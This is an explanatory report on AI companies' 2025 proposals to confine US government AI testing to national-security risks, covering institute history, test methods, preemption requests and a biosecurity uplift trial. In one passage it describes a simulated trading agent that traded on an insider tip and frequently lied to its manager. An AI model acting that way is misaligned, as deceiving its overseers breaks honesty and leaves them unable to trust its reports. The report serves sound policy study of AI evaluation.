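# Company arguments for confining government AI testing to national-security risks

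## What government AI testing is and why its scope is disputed

In government AI testing, public bodies examine advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, usually before or soon after release. The United Kingdom and the United States each founded a testing institute in early November 2023. Both institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

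In 2025 several of the companies that build AI models told the US government that its AI testing institute should concentrate on a few national-security threats: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. In 2023 the institute's founders had described a broader job that included discrimination and privacy.

### How an institute tests a model

A government testing institute doesn't own the models it examines, so it needs developers to give it access. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In August 2024 it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Claude and ChatGPT. Each memorandum provides for access to the company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety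 Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Neither is legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. By then, every major American developer was voluntarily taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

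The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes four kinds of test. Staff first run broad but shallow automated question sets to see roughly where a model is strong. Experts in the relevant field then look for abilities the questions missed and try to break the model's safeguards, which is known as red-teaming. Uplift studies compare what people can do with the model's help to what they can do with existing tools such as web search. In 2023 the British testers found that chatbots and web search often gave people much the same information. The chatbots sometimes added useful coaching, but they were frequently wrong. For agents, which are AI systems that plan over several steps and use tools such as a browser, testers set whole tasks and see how far the system gets.

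Developers frequently give CAISI, the US testing institute, versions of their models with safeguards weakened or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They do this because a tester who gets only refusals learns little about what information the model could provide. By that month, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released to the public.

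The results go to the developer, who may or may not act on them, but they are not always published. The British institute said in 2024 that it would publish some of its results and keep its methods confidential to prevent anyone from using them to manipulate the outcome. The US institute has also published assessments, but Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June 2026 that administration officials had told the institute to stop publishing them.

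Neither institute can block a release. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said that the British institute was not a regulator, would not be responsible for release decisions and would not designate any system as "safe". The American institute has no veto and no permanent basis in law. Representative Lori Trahan complained in 2026 that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong. The blogger thezvi quoted her statement in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*.

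In June 2026 the Commerce Department itself, rather than the institute, temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). That August the White House finalised a testing framework that it describes as voluntary, but it had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. If that is right, the institute's findings could have more effect than its own powers suggest.

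### Two institutes, several names

The White House announced the American institute on 1 November 2023. The British government established its own the next day from an existing Frontier AI Taskforce, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Established AI Safety Institute*. Both were originally called the AI Safety Institute and were later renamed. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept the abbreviation UK AISI.

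The American institute has had three names. It was US AISI until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order for now gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, but the new name does not mean that the institute tests such systems.

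### What the American founders asked for

The American institute's original remit had two parts, testing and guidance, which later arguments about its scope tend to treat as one. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute was to create guidelines, tools and benchmarks for "evaluating and mitigating dangerous capabilities" and to run its own evaluations, including red-teaming, to identify and reduce AI risk. It was also to write technical guidance for regulators considering rules or enforcement, on subjects including watermarking, the authentication of human-made content, transparency, privacy and "harmful algorithmic discrimination".

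The White House's wording placed discrimination under guidance rather than testing. The institute could still test frontier models for bias, since "AI risk" is broad enough to cover it, but was not clearly required to. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) suggested a broader scope, with testing environments in which researchers could "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts". Known impacts are harms already occurring, and few people in 2023 would have counted AI-built weapons among them.

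Documents from 2024 kept the institute's scope general. In May, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released a strategic vision for the institute, based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. NIST's summary, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, lists goals for the science, practice and coordination of AI safety and singles out no class of risk. NIST described the August agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as covering research "across a range of risk areas".

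The British government was more explicit, listing societal impacts among the things to test, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. It specified psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to trust in institutions, and systemic discrimination. The two institutes therefore began with similar names but rather different commitments on fairness. The American institute's founding papers gave it a broad mandate to examine risk and a specific duty to advise on discrimination, but they are not enough to support the claim that it later gave up testing for bias.

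In June 2025 the Commerce Department replaced that mandate with a focus on "demonstrable risks". Its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Some work on bias continued elsewhere in NIST. A separate consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, which dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026, has a task group on the bias and limitations of generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

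### What a test can measure

Tests of AI models look for three different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

A capability test measures whether a model can do something, such as translate a lease into Polish, when someone asks or pushes it to. The British institute gave a series of language models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Such a test has right answers, and testers can repeat it on every new model, but a low score may only mean that they failed to draw out an ability the model has.

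A propensity test measures what a model tends to do without being asked, rather than what it is able to do. Apollo Research, a British testing company, ran one for the summit at which the UK launched its institute. The researchers made a language model the trading agent of a simulated firm and told it that insider trading is illegal. One simulated colleague then warned it that the firm might go bankrupt, and another gave it a tip about a coming merger. The agent bought the stock in 70% of runs, and when its manager asked whether it had known about the merger, it frequently lied. The British institute cautioned that this was one example in an artificial setting, and that nobody should infer from it how often agents would behave this way in real use. Propensity tests generally have this limitation, because their results depend on the situation the tester invents.

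The third thing is how AI affects people in ordinary use, such as whether a woman who asks a chatbot for advice about her marriage every evening for a year is better or worse off for it. The British institute approached this sort of question with a test of career advice. It made up profiles of teenagers, varied their sex and their parents' occupations, and had a model play a friend recommending a career. When a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended diplomat 93% of the time and historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74% of the time.

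That experiment measured only the advice. Finding out what happened to people who took it requires real users and time, so the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected part of this work to happen after release, using usage data and incident reports. An institute whose main asset is early access to unreleased models is better placed to test their capabilities than their effects.

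### Four kinds of harm

The dispute over scope is mostly about which harms an institute should look for, and four terms recur in it.

Misuse is harm that a person does on purpose with an AI system, for example by getting help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Societal harm arises across many ordinary uses without anyone intending it, as when a model gives worse advice to poorer teenagers or worsens the mental state of someone who confides in it. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. The trading agent is a small simulated case. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment can lead to this, but most misaligned acts would fall far short of it; for example, a manager who discovers the illegal trade can still switch the agent off.

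The categories overlap. In the British founding paper, persuasion appears both among the abilities that could help malicious actors and among societal impacts. This is reasonable, since a model that is good at changing minds may serve a propagandist and may also mislead an ordinary user without anyone intending it.

The choice of risks also determines the test method to a fair extent, because each kind of harm tends to need a different kind of test. For misuse, the tester can assume a user with bad intentions, so a capability test answers much of the question. Testing for misalignment means examining the model's own tendencies, and testing for societal harm means examining effects. The British department wrote of "abilities and tendencies" that might lead to loss of control, which calls for tests of both, but three months later the institute said its evaluations focused on measuring capabilities.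 Even a body with a wide remit therefore began with what it could measure most easily.

### The request for comments of February 2025

Most of the company proposals about the US institute come from one consultation. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), published on 6 February, invited the public to propose policies for the new administration's AI strategy. President Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, three days after he revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The institute existed in large part to support the Commerce Department's duties under that order, so the revocation left its purpose, and perhaps its survival, open to argument.

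Anyone could submit one reply of up to fifteen pages by 15 March. Officials welcomed any topic in AI policy and gave about twenty examples, including cybersecurity, national defence, and technical and safety standards. The examples did not include discrimination or the institute. Officials said the plan was meant to sustain American "AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. Respondents therefore knew what officials wanted to hear, which is a reason to read the submissions as advocacy, though not to disbelieve them.

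Respondents included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as think tanks, trade associations and news publishers. According to an overview by Just Security, an online law and policy journal, several respondents wanted to keep the institute, some of them specifically for national-security testing. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, asked that NIST also assess the effectiveness and fairness of AI systems.

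Nobody disputes the shortage of testing capacity behind these requests. In February 2024 the British institute had two dozen researchers and acknowledged that it could not evaluate every released model. It gave priority to risks that were "both significant and plausible" and for which it had the expertise or could find a partner who did. Its parent department had also said that only governments can run national-security tests, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. These are sensible reasons to do some tests first, but they are not enough to show that an institute should leave the others undone.

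## What the companies asked for

A company that asks the government to test AI models for help with biological weapons could be making any of three requests. It could want the institute to add the subject to its existing work, to put it ahead of other subjects when staff and computing time run short, or to drop the other subjects altogether. Each request needs its own justification. If a company shows that its model can provide worrying information about pathogens, the institute clearly should look into pathogens, but the company has given no reason why the institute shouldn't also look at how the model treats job applicants.

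Four replies to the February 2025 request for comments contain the industry's clearest proposals for government testing. Anthropic sent its reply on 6 March, and OpenAI and Google sent theirs on 13 March. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the large developers support, followed on 14 March. The government later published 10,068 responses, according to NITRD's official page, *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*.

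None of the four respondents explicitly asked the government to stop testing for bias or to ignore misaligned models. The claim that they wanted this is an inference from what they left out, and it is fairly strong for OpenAI and weak for the others.

### What they wanted tested

Anthropic (2025) gave the most detailed account of how testing should work. It asked the administration to preserve the institute, whose survival was then in doubt, and to build on the institute's agreements with developers. Under Anthropic's proposal, NIST would work with the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security to write national-security evaluations and a protocol for running them systematically. Testing would require classified computing, in the cloud and on government premises, and a team that understood both AI and national security.

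These tests were for what Anthropic called "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work alone for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment through digital connections. The company thought such systems could appear as early as late 2026 or 2027, so it was partly asking the government to prepare. It described the government's task as assessing any such system, foreign or domestic, for "national security uses and misuses".

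Anthropic also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model, was getting better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development, which it had checked in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. It had also tested R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek distributes free online, with questions about biological weapons. R1 answered most of them, even when the questioner's bad intent was obvious. Anthropic did not consider R1 capable enough to be a direct national-security concern, but it argued that the government should be able to examine later models quickly. These findings are good reasons to test for biological risks, but they don't bear on what else the institute should do.

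Of the four respondents, only Anthropic raised the possibility of compulsory testing. It wrote that if evidence showed AI systems posed critical national-security risks, the law should require developers, including Anthropic, to test for them. Because the government first had to be able to gather that evidence, Anthropic asked for a testing body immediately and a legal duty later if the body found such risks. That duty would have covered only national-security risks.

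OpenAI (2025) proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" to protect and strengthen American national security. The Commerce Department would oversee it with the White House's AI czar, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". This was much weaker support for the institute than Anthropic's call to "preserve" it. OpenAI did not much mind whether the existing institute did the job, as long as companies had a single "front door" to the federal government.

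Under OpenAI's proposal, officials would run test facilities at secure federal sites and coordinate technical standards for protecting frontier models from national-security risks. They would also compare American models with foreign ones and check the foreign ones for back doors, hidden ways for an outsider to get into or control a system. OpenAI gave cyber and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats as examples of risks that frontier models make worse. It listed economic espionage by China separately, as a risk from other states.

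OpenAI introduced cyber and CBRN with "e.g.", so the list is formally open, and it wanted the government to stay informed about "AI risks", with no qualifier. It's hard to see where a tightly scoped national-security framework would include tests of whether a model steers poorer teenagers away from diplomacy, even if a generous reading of that wording could cover almost anything. If the Commerce Department had turned the institute into this framework and nothing more, such tests would have fallen outside its work. The proposal is therefore the closest of the four to "test only this", but the limit comes from its design, and OpenAI never wrote that the institute should leave other harms alone.

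Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) does not name the institute. Google encouraged the Commerce Department, and NIST in particular, to continue their work on standards and frontier security. Google considered it "particularly valuable" for the government to be able to evaluate frontier models in areas where it has unique expertise, such as national security, CBRN and cybersecurity.

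Google's domestic proposal is a case of "test this first", because "particularly" ranks these areas above others without ruling the others out. In its next sentence, Google asked for Commerce and NIST to lead on voluntary evaluations for "major AI risks", a broader term that it left undefined. Someone at NIST who considered bias a major risk could have included a bias evaluation. Google also wanted the agencies to develop safety benchmarks, write guidelines for responsible scaling and help a private evaluation industry grow.

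Google's international proposal is narrower. It wanted a norm of "home government" testing, in which a developer whose model has abilities critical to national security works with its own government on "narrowly targeted, scientifically rigorous assessments". Other countries would accept the results and let the developer into their markets without further government evaluations. Google called this "test once, run everywhere". This makes sense for weapons risks, because a model's knowledge of nerve agents is the same in every country, but less sense for harms that depend on language, local law or local prejudice. Although Google did not ask for this outcome, a country that accepted American evaluations in place of its own would have no results on those harms if the Americans had tested only for weapons and cyberattack risks.

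The Frontier Model Forum (2025) advised the government to continue supporting national-security testing, with test facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories and voluntary evaluations by government experts before and after release. It also wanted closer coordination with foreign testing bodies, including UK AISI. It didn't rank national-security testing above other kinds or ask the government to limit itself to that testing. The forum described its efforts as focused "primarily" on CBRN and advanced cyber threats, but this referred to its own work, not to what the government should test. Elsewhere in its reply, it paired national security with "public safety" without defining the latter, but its passage on government testing mentions only national security.

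Groups with no models to sell made similar requests. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted the institute to keep the White House informed about models with advanced biological and cyber abilities and to evaluate foreign models (ARI 2025). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, listed "national security-focused model evaluation capacity" among the six subjects of IFP (2025). Commercial interest therefore can't fully explain the focus on weapons and cyberattacks, though it may explain more about what some companies added to their requests for that focus.

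### Access in exchange for legal relief

OpenAI proposed government testing as part of an exchange in which the government would receive "learnings and access, where appropriate", and companies would get relief from state legislation. The proposal appeared in a chapter headed "Preemption", the term for a federal law overriding state laws on the same matter. OpenAI called the exchange a tradition but gave no earlier example.

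Companies would take part voluntarily. In return, the government would give them classified intelligence about threats and protect any information they shared. It would also make it easier for them to win federal contracts, including national-security projects, and remove obstacles to their own internal work on national security. Participating companies would also receive liability protections. Elsewhere in the submission, OpenAI asked the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data and to speed up the security clearances that AI companies need for this work. A testing body devoted to national security would therefore have suited a business OpenAI hoped to build, though the company may have had other reasons for proposing one.

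It is not entirely clear how much legal relief OpenAI wanted, because it described the relief in two ways. At the start of the chapter it complained of "781 and counting" AI-related state bills, a count that covers AI bills of every sort, and offered the framework as relief from them. Near the end it asked for preemption of state rules "that focus on frontier model security". Its example was California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models that the state's governor vetoed in September 2024.

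OpenAI's preemption request was limited to state laws on frontier model security. It would leave in place a state law requiring employers to check their hiring software for racial bias, even though such a law belongs among the 781 AI-related bills in the opening complaint. OpenAI did not ask Congress to override bias laws by name. Critics who say that it asked for this are relying on that complaint, and perhaps on the equally broad demand that state legislation should not undermine America's "innovation lead", rather than on the specific request.

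Whether the narrow testing scope is harmless depends heavily on how broad the preemption is, which OpenAI's wording leaves uncertain. Under the specific request, the two sides of the trade match reasonably well, since federal experts would examine frontier models for security risks and states would give up laws on the same subject. But if the relief covered all AI bills, a company could escape a state's discrimination rules by letting federal officials test whether its model could help with cyberattacks, and nobody would have examined the model for discrimination.

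OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress can preempt state law. The Commerce Department could have opened the front door by itself, but it could not have delivered preemption, the largest benefit to the companies. OpenAI also did not explain what a participating company would have to show in the tests, or whether it would lose the legal protection if the results were bad. One of OpenAI's general principles is that developers should follow common-sense technical standards and be "held accountable when they don't". Liability protection for taking part in a voluntary programme fits badly with that principle, unless the protection depends on meeting the standards.

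Google also asked for legal relief but did not offer testing in exchange. It wanted federal preemption of state laws that "affect" frontier models. That wording is broader than OpenAI's "focus on", since a state law against discriminatory chatbots would affect a frontier model even if it wasn't written with such models in mind. Google also argued that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's lifecycle should be liable for that step, and that developers should not be responsible when customers or end users misuse a model.

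Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* put that last request bluntly, saying Google would not want to be held responsible if someone used a future version of Gemini to create a new pathogen. Google's rule about control is reasonable in many settings, because the original developer often can't see what a customer does with its model. But the rule is weakest for the risks Google wanted the government to test for. A developer who knows from a CBRN evaluation that its model gives real help with a weapon has some control over whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

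In their submissions, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum asked for national-security testing without asking for preemption of state law or protection from liability. Anthropic wanted several things that would help its business, including 50 gigawatts of new electrical power for the industry by 2027 and much wider use of AI by federal agencies, but it did not make cooperation with testers depend on any of them. It also wanted the government to encourage companies to disclose more about how they develop and test their models.

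### What they left out

None of the four submissions contains the words "bias", "discrimination" or "misalignment", or the phrase "loss of control". A word search can miss ideas phrased differently, so the passages closest to these topics are worth reading.

Anthropic came closest to raising misalignment. It suggested that the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence study what might be needed to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that act with considerable independence. This could refer to preventing models from escaping their operators' control. But Anthropic 
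included the suggestion in a list of measures to protect AI companies from theft and foreign spying, so "control" may only mean keeping unauthorized people from getting the models. Either way, Anthropic proposed a study by other agencies rather than testing by the institute.

OpenAI raised concerns about hidden behaviour only in foreign models. It warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and it wanted the government to check foreign models for "malign influence". The methods used to look for such behaviour might well also reveal misalignment in an American model, but OpenAI did not suggest using them for that.

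Anthropic wanted the Census Bureau to ask people and businesses how they use AI, so that the government could track its effects on jobs and the economy. It thus regarded at least one broad social effect as the government's responsibility, and wanted statisticians to do the work. That seems sensible for employment, which surveys already measure. Anthropic made no comparable proposal for bias. Google discussed privacy, labels for AI-generated content and documentation of human oversight, but did not propose government tests for these either.

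Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also sent submissions. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan* summarises all three without reporting a position on what the institute should test, though a short summary could easily have omitted one. According to PYMNTS, Amazon concentrated on energy, training, international standards and the government's own use of AI. Meta defended open models, which anyone can download, and warned that differing state rules would raise costs. Microsoft's requests included better access to public data and laws against deepfake fraud. All three companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, which is some evidence of their views on testing, though members need not agree with everything their trade body writes.

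Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced agreements with the American and British institutes to help reduce "national security and large-scale public safety risks". ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* quotes the company giving cyberattacks and other criminal misuse as examples. But Microsoft manages the same two classes of risk in its own models under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has thresholds for loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as for CBRN weapons and offensive cyber operations. Microsoft's use of the phrase can therefore include much more than weapons and hacking.

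The table compares the four submissions and adds what PYMNTS reported about the other three companies. The last column shows which of the three requests is closest to what each company asked for.

| Respondent | Date (2025) | Risks named for government testing | Bias or misalignment mentioned? | Asked in return, or alongside | Nearest request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | National-security misuse, especially biological weapons and cyber | Neither; one line on control of highly agentic models | No legal relief | Test this |
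| OpenAI | 13 March | National-security risks, with cyber and CBRN as examples; back doors and malign influence in foreign models | Neither | In return: liability protection, preemption of state laws on frontier model security, easier contracting | Test only this, by implication |
| Google | 13 March | National security, CBRN and cyber; also "major AI risks" | Neither | Alongside: preemption of state laws affecting frontier models, no liability for users' misuse, foreign acceptance of home-government tests | Test this first |
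| Frontier Model Forum | 14 March | National security, especially CBRN | Neither | No legal relief | Test this |
| Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | By 15 March | None in PYMNTS's summary | Neither in the summary | Meta: warned of fragmented state rules | Not enough evidence |

The companies' silence about bias doesn't show that they thought nobody should test for it, because the notice in the Federal Register (2025) asked for "priority actions". But they did have space to mention it. The limit was fifteen pages. Google used twelve, including part of a page on how the patent office reviews mistaken patents, and Anthropic used ten, including a passage on the questions in a government survey of how Americans spend their time. Both could have added a sentence on fairness testing, so they left it out for some reason other than space, though the omission alone doesn't reveal which.

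A company may not have mentioned bias because it thinks other laws already deal with it. According to PYMNTS, Uber argued that existing rules on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection cover most of the risks from AI. Google similarly asked for regulation to build on the rules of each sector, but it did not mention discrimination. A company with this view may have no objection to a bias test but expect an employment or banking regulator to ask for it. A company's silence therefore doesn't show whether it thinks bias matters.

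The companies may also have chosen their words to suit the administration. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, thought that the company was presenting its usual worries about AI as national-security concerns because the administration would accept them in that form. He compared this to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. His reading is plausible, given that Anthropic used the word "safety" only in the names of institutes and of a report that it cited. But if companies did tailor their language, their submissions are poor evidence of everything they wanted tested, which equally weakens the claims that they opposed broader testing and that they privately supported it.

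Platformer also counted uses of the word "safety" in the submissions and reported none in Meta's and only one in OpenAI's. OpenAI actually used it three times, once in the institute's name and twice in a passage about standards and regulators abroad. The miscount hardly matters, because none of the three uses concerns what the government should look for in a model.

### Company positions before the 2024 election

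The record from 2023 and 2024 only partly supports the claim that the companies asked for the same narrow scope before Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election. If they did, they could hardly have adopted it to please his administration.

The focus on national security is older than the election. For its joint exercises with the two government institutes, Anthropic cited its June 2024 announcement of an earlier model. For the idea of compulsory testing, it cited *The case for targeted regulation*, an essay it published that October. Both Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum also appealed to official national-security memoranda on AI. The one Anthropic cited dates from October 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, and Anthropic credited it with making it possible to develop strong testing within government. Companies that asked for national-security tests in March 2025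 were therefore asking the new administration to continue something its predecessor had begun.

Earlier statements by other companies were broader in some respects. Microsoft's (2024) February reply to NIST's request for information about the agency's duties under Biden's executive order began with the principles that guide the company's own AI work, listing fairness first. A month later, Meta (2024) advised the government to continue its work through NIST and through the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Those commitments included research on harmful bias and discrimination as well as testing for biological and cyber risks. However, neither company was discussing the limits of a testing institute, and Microsoft's listing of fairness among its own principles was not a request for the government to test for it.

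The companies' views on whether testing should be compulsory may have changed more than their views on what it should cover. In July 2023 Microsoft (2023) promised to support a licensing regime, under which developers would need the government's permission to develop and deploy highly capable models. By March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members included Microsoft, was asking for voluntary evaluations, as were OpenAI and Google. Only Anthropic still mentioned a possible requirement to test.

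These documents are too few to show when the narrow scope first appeared, or whether any company had earlier asked for bias testing and then dropped the request. They do make it unlikely that the companies invented the national-security case for the new administration. Nothing comparable to OpenAI's phrase "tightly-scoped" appears in the earlier statements by Microsoft and Meta. That phrase, more than the interest in weapons and cyberattacks, would confine testing to national-security risks rather than only prioritize them.

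## What counts as a national-security risk

How much a national-security remit leaves out depends on what "national security" covers. Neither of the two main official texts on the American institute's testing defines the phrase. Both give examples, and the later text gives fewer.

### The lists of 2024 and 2025

The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) put the institute in charge of unclassified government testing of frontier models before release. It listed four examples of risks to assess: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", plus "other risks as appropriate". The institute's testing should also address, again "as appropriate", risks to civil rights and civil liberties, including privacy, discrimination and bias. The institute therefore had a written instruction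 to test for bias, which its founding papers had not clearly contained, although "as appropriate" left officials to decide how much of this testing to do.

A second list in the memorandum comes closer to a definition. Within 180 days the institute was to test at least two unreleased models for "capabilities that might pose a threat to national security". These were the ability to aid offensive cyber operations, to speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, to "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", and to automate the creation of other models with such abilities. The institute could add other risks it identified. Autonomous behaviour was on both lists but bias was only on the first, so the Biden administration considered bias a proper subject for government testing without calling it a threat to national security.

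On 3 June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce told the renamed institute to evaluate "AI capabilities that may pose risks to national security" and to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those are the first three examples from 2024. The fourth, system autonomy, is missing, as is the instruction about civil rights and bias.

| Subject | Memorandum, October 2024 | Commerce statement, June 2025 |
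|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes, with separate classified tests by the National Security Agency | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological risks | Yes, but as a job for the Energy Department | No mention |
| System autonomy and autonomous malicious behaviour | Yes | Not among the examples |
| Automated development of other dangerous models | Yes | No mention |
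| Discrimination, privacy and free expression | Yes, "as appropriate" | No mention |
| Harassment and impersonation | Guidance for developers only | No mention |
| Foreign influence and back doors | No mention in the instructions on testing | Yes, in adversaries' systems |

In 2024, the Energy Department was already responsible for testing AI for nuclear risks, partly because the tests could involve restricted data. Under the 2025 statement, the institute was to coordinate with that department, so the absence of nuclear weapons from the 2025 examples is less significant than it looks. Companies that asked for "CBRN" testing were asking for work that the government had divided among several agencies.

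The purpose of the testing changed more than the examples did. In 2024 the institute was to test for "safety, security, and trustworthiness", which included national security. In 2025 the Commerce Department limited the institute's evaluations of dangerous capabilities to those relevant to national security. An official who wanted to examine a model for bias in 2024 had only to consider it appropriate, but a year later would have had to argue that the bias endangered the country.

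Even so, the 2025 list is not exhaustive. The department wrote "focus on" and "such as", so the institute could add system autonomy without contradicting its instructions. In June 2026 President Trump signed his own national-security memorandum, which revoked certain Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. But in November 2026 the institute's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still described its testing with the department's 2025 sentence, changing only "AI" to "SI".

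Other official texts draw the boundary slightly differently. According to the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for evaluations of cyber risks and of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives misuse. That added explosives less than two months after the Commerce statement. The plan also called for the government to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* interprets as an allusion to AI safety. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) summarised the institute's tasks using the three 2025 examples but omitted the word "demonstrable".

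Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not make the phrase any clearer. He complained that others had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation, then promised that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory.

### From a threat to a test

Testers usually begin with a threat, which is a person with a harmful aim and limited means, such as a student with almost no laboratory training who wants to make a dangerous virus. They can't let anyone try that, so they choose a harmless task that needs similar skills.

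Testers then need something to compare the result with. In an uplift study, this is a second group working without the model. If there is no second group, testers can set a threshold, such as the model completing the whole task by itself or answering as well as a specialist.

A test result supports a claim about the task tested, under the conditions of the test. To draw a conclusion about the threat, the tester has to assume that the skills carry over to a real attack, that a real attacker would use the model about as well as the people in the test did, and that nothing missing from the test, such as the difficulty of buying the materials, would have stopped the attacker. Each assumption may be reasonable, but the test doesn't establish them.

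Even a convincing result from a capability test measures only part of a risk. In December 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 17 federal assessments of what AI could do to critical infrastructure such as dams and emergency services. None measured both how bad the harm would be and how likely it was, according to FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government's AI risk assessments, watchdog says*. A capability test doesn't measure either directly. It shows whether a model could remove one obstacle to causing harm, usually a lack of skill, but not how many people want to cause that harm or what else stands in their way.

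### What "demonstrable" could mean

The Commerce Department did not explain "demonstrable". The term might mean that someone has already shown that AI makes a harm more likely, or only that a test can show whether a model can cause the harm. The second standard is much easier to meet, and the difference matters for biosecurity, one of the department's examples.

The best public evidence on biosecurity comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could search the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google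 DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

The participants got goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling two pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

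So few people finished that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of its level without AI, or raising it to more than two and a half times that level. It therefore doesn't show that the models made people perform worse, or that they gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

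There were some signs that AI helped. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared to 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

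The trial is therefore decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what beginners could do in a laboratory within eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about making an actual weapon, which would be harder because it would also require obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. A trained biologist, or a beginner with a newer model, might benefit more from the help. The researchers warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, whose request for national-security testing named CBRN threats, was one of the trial's two funders but had no authority over its design.

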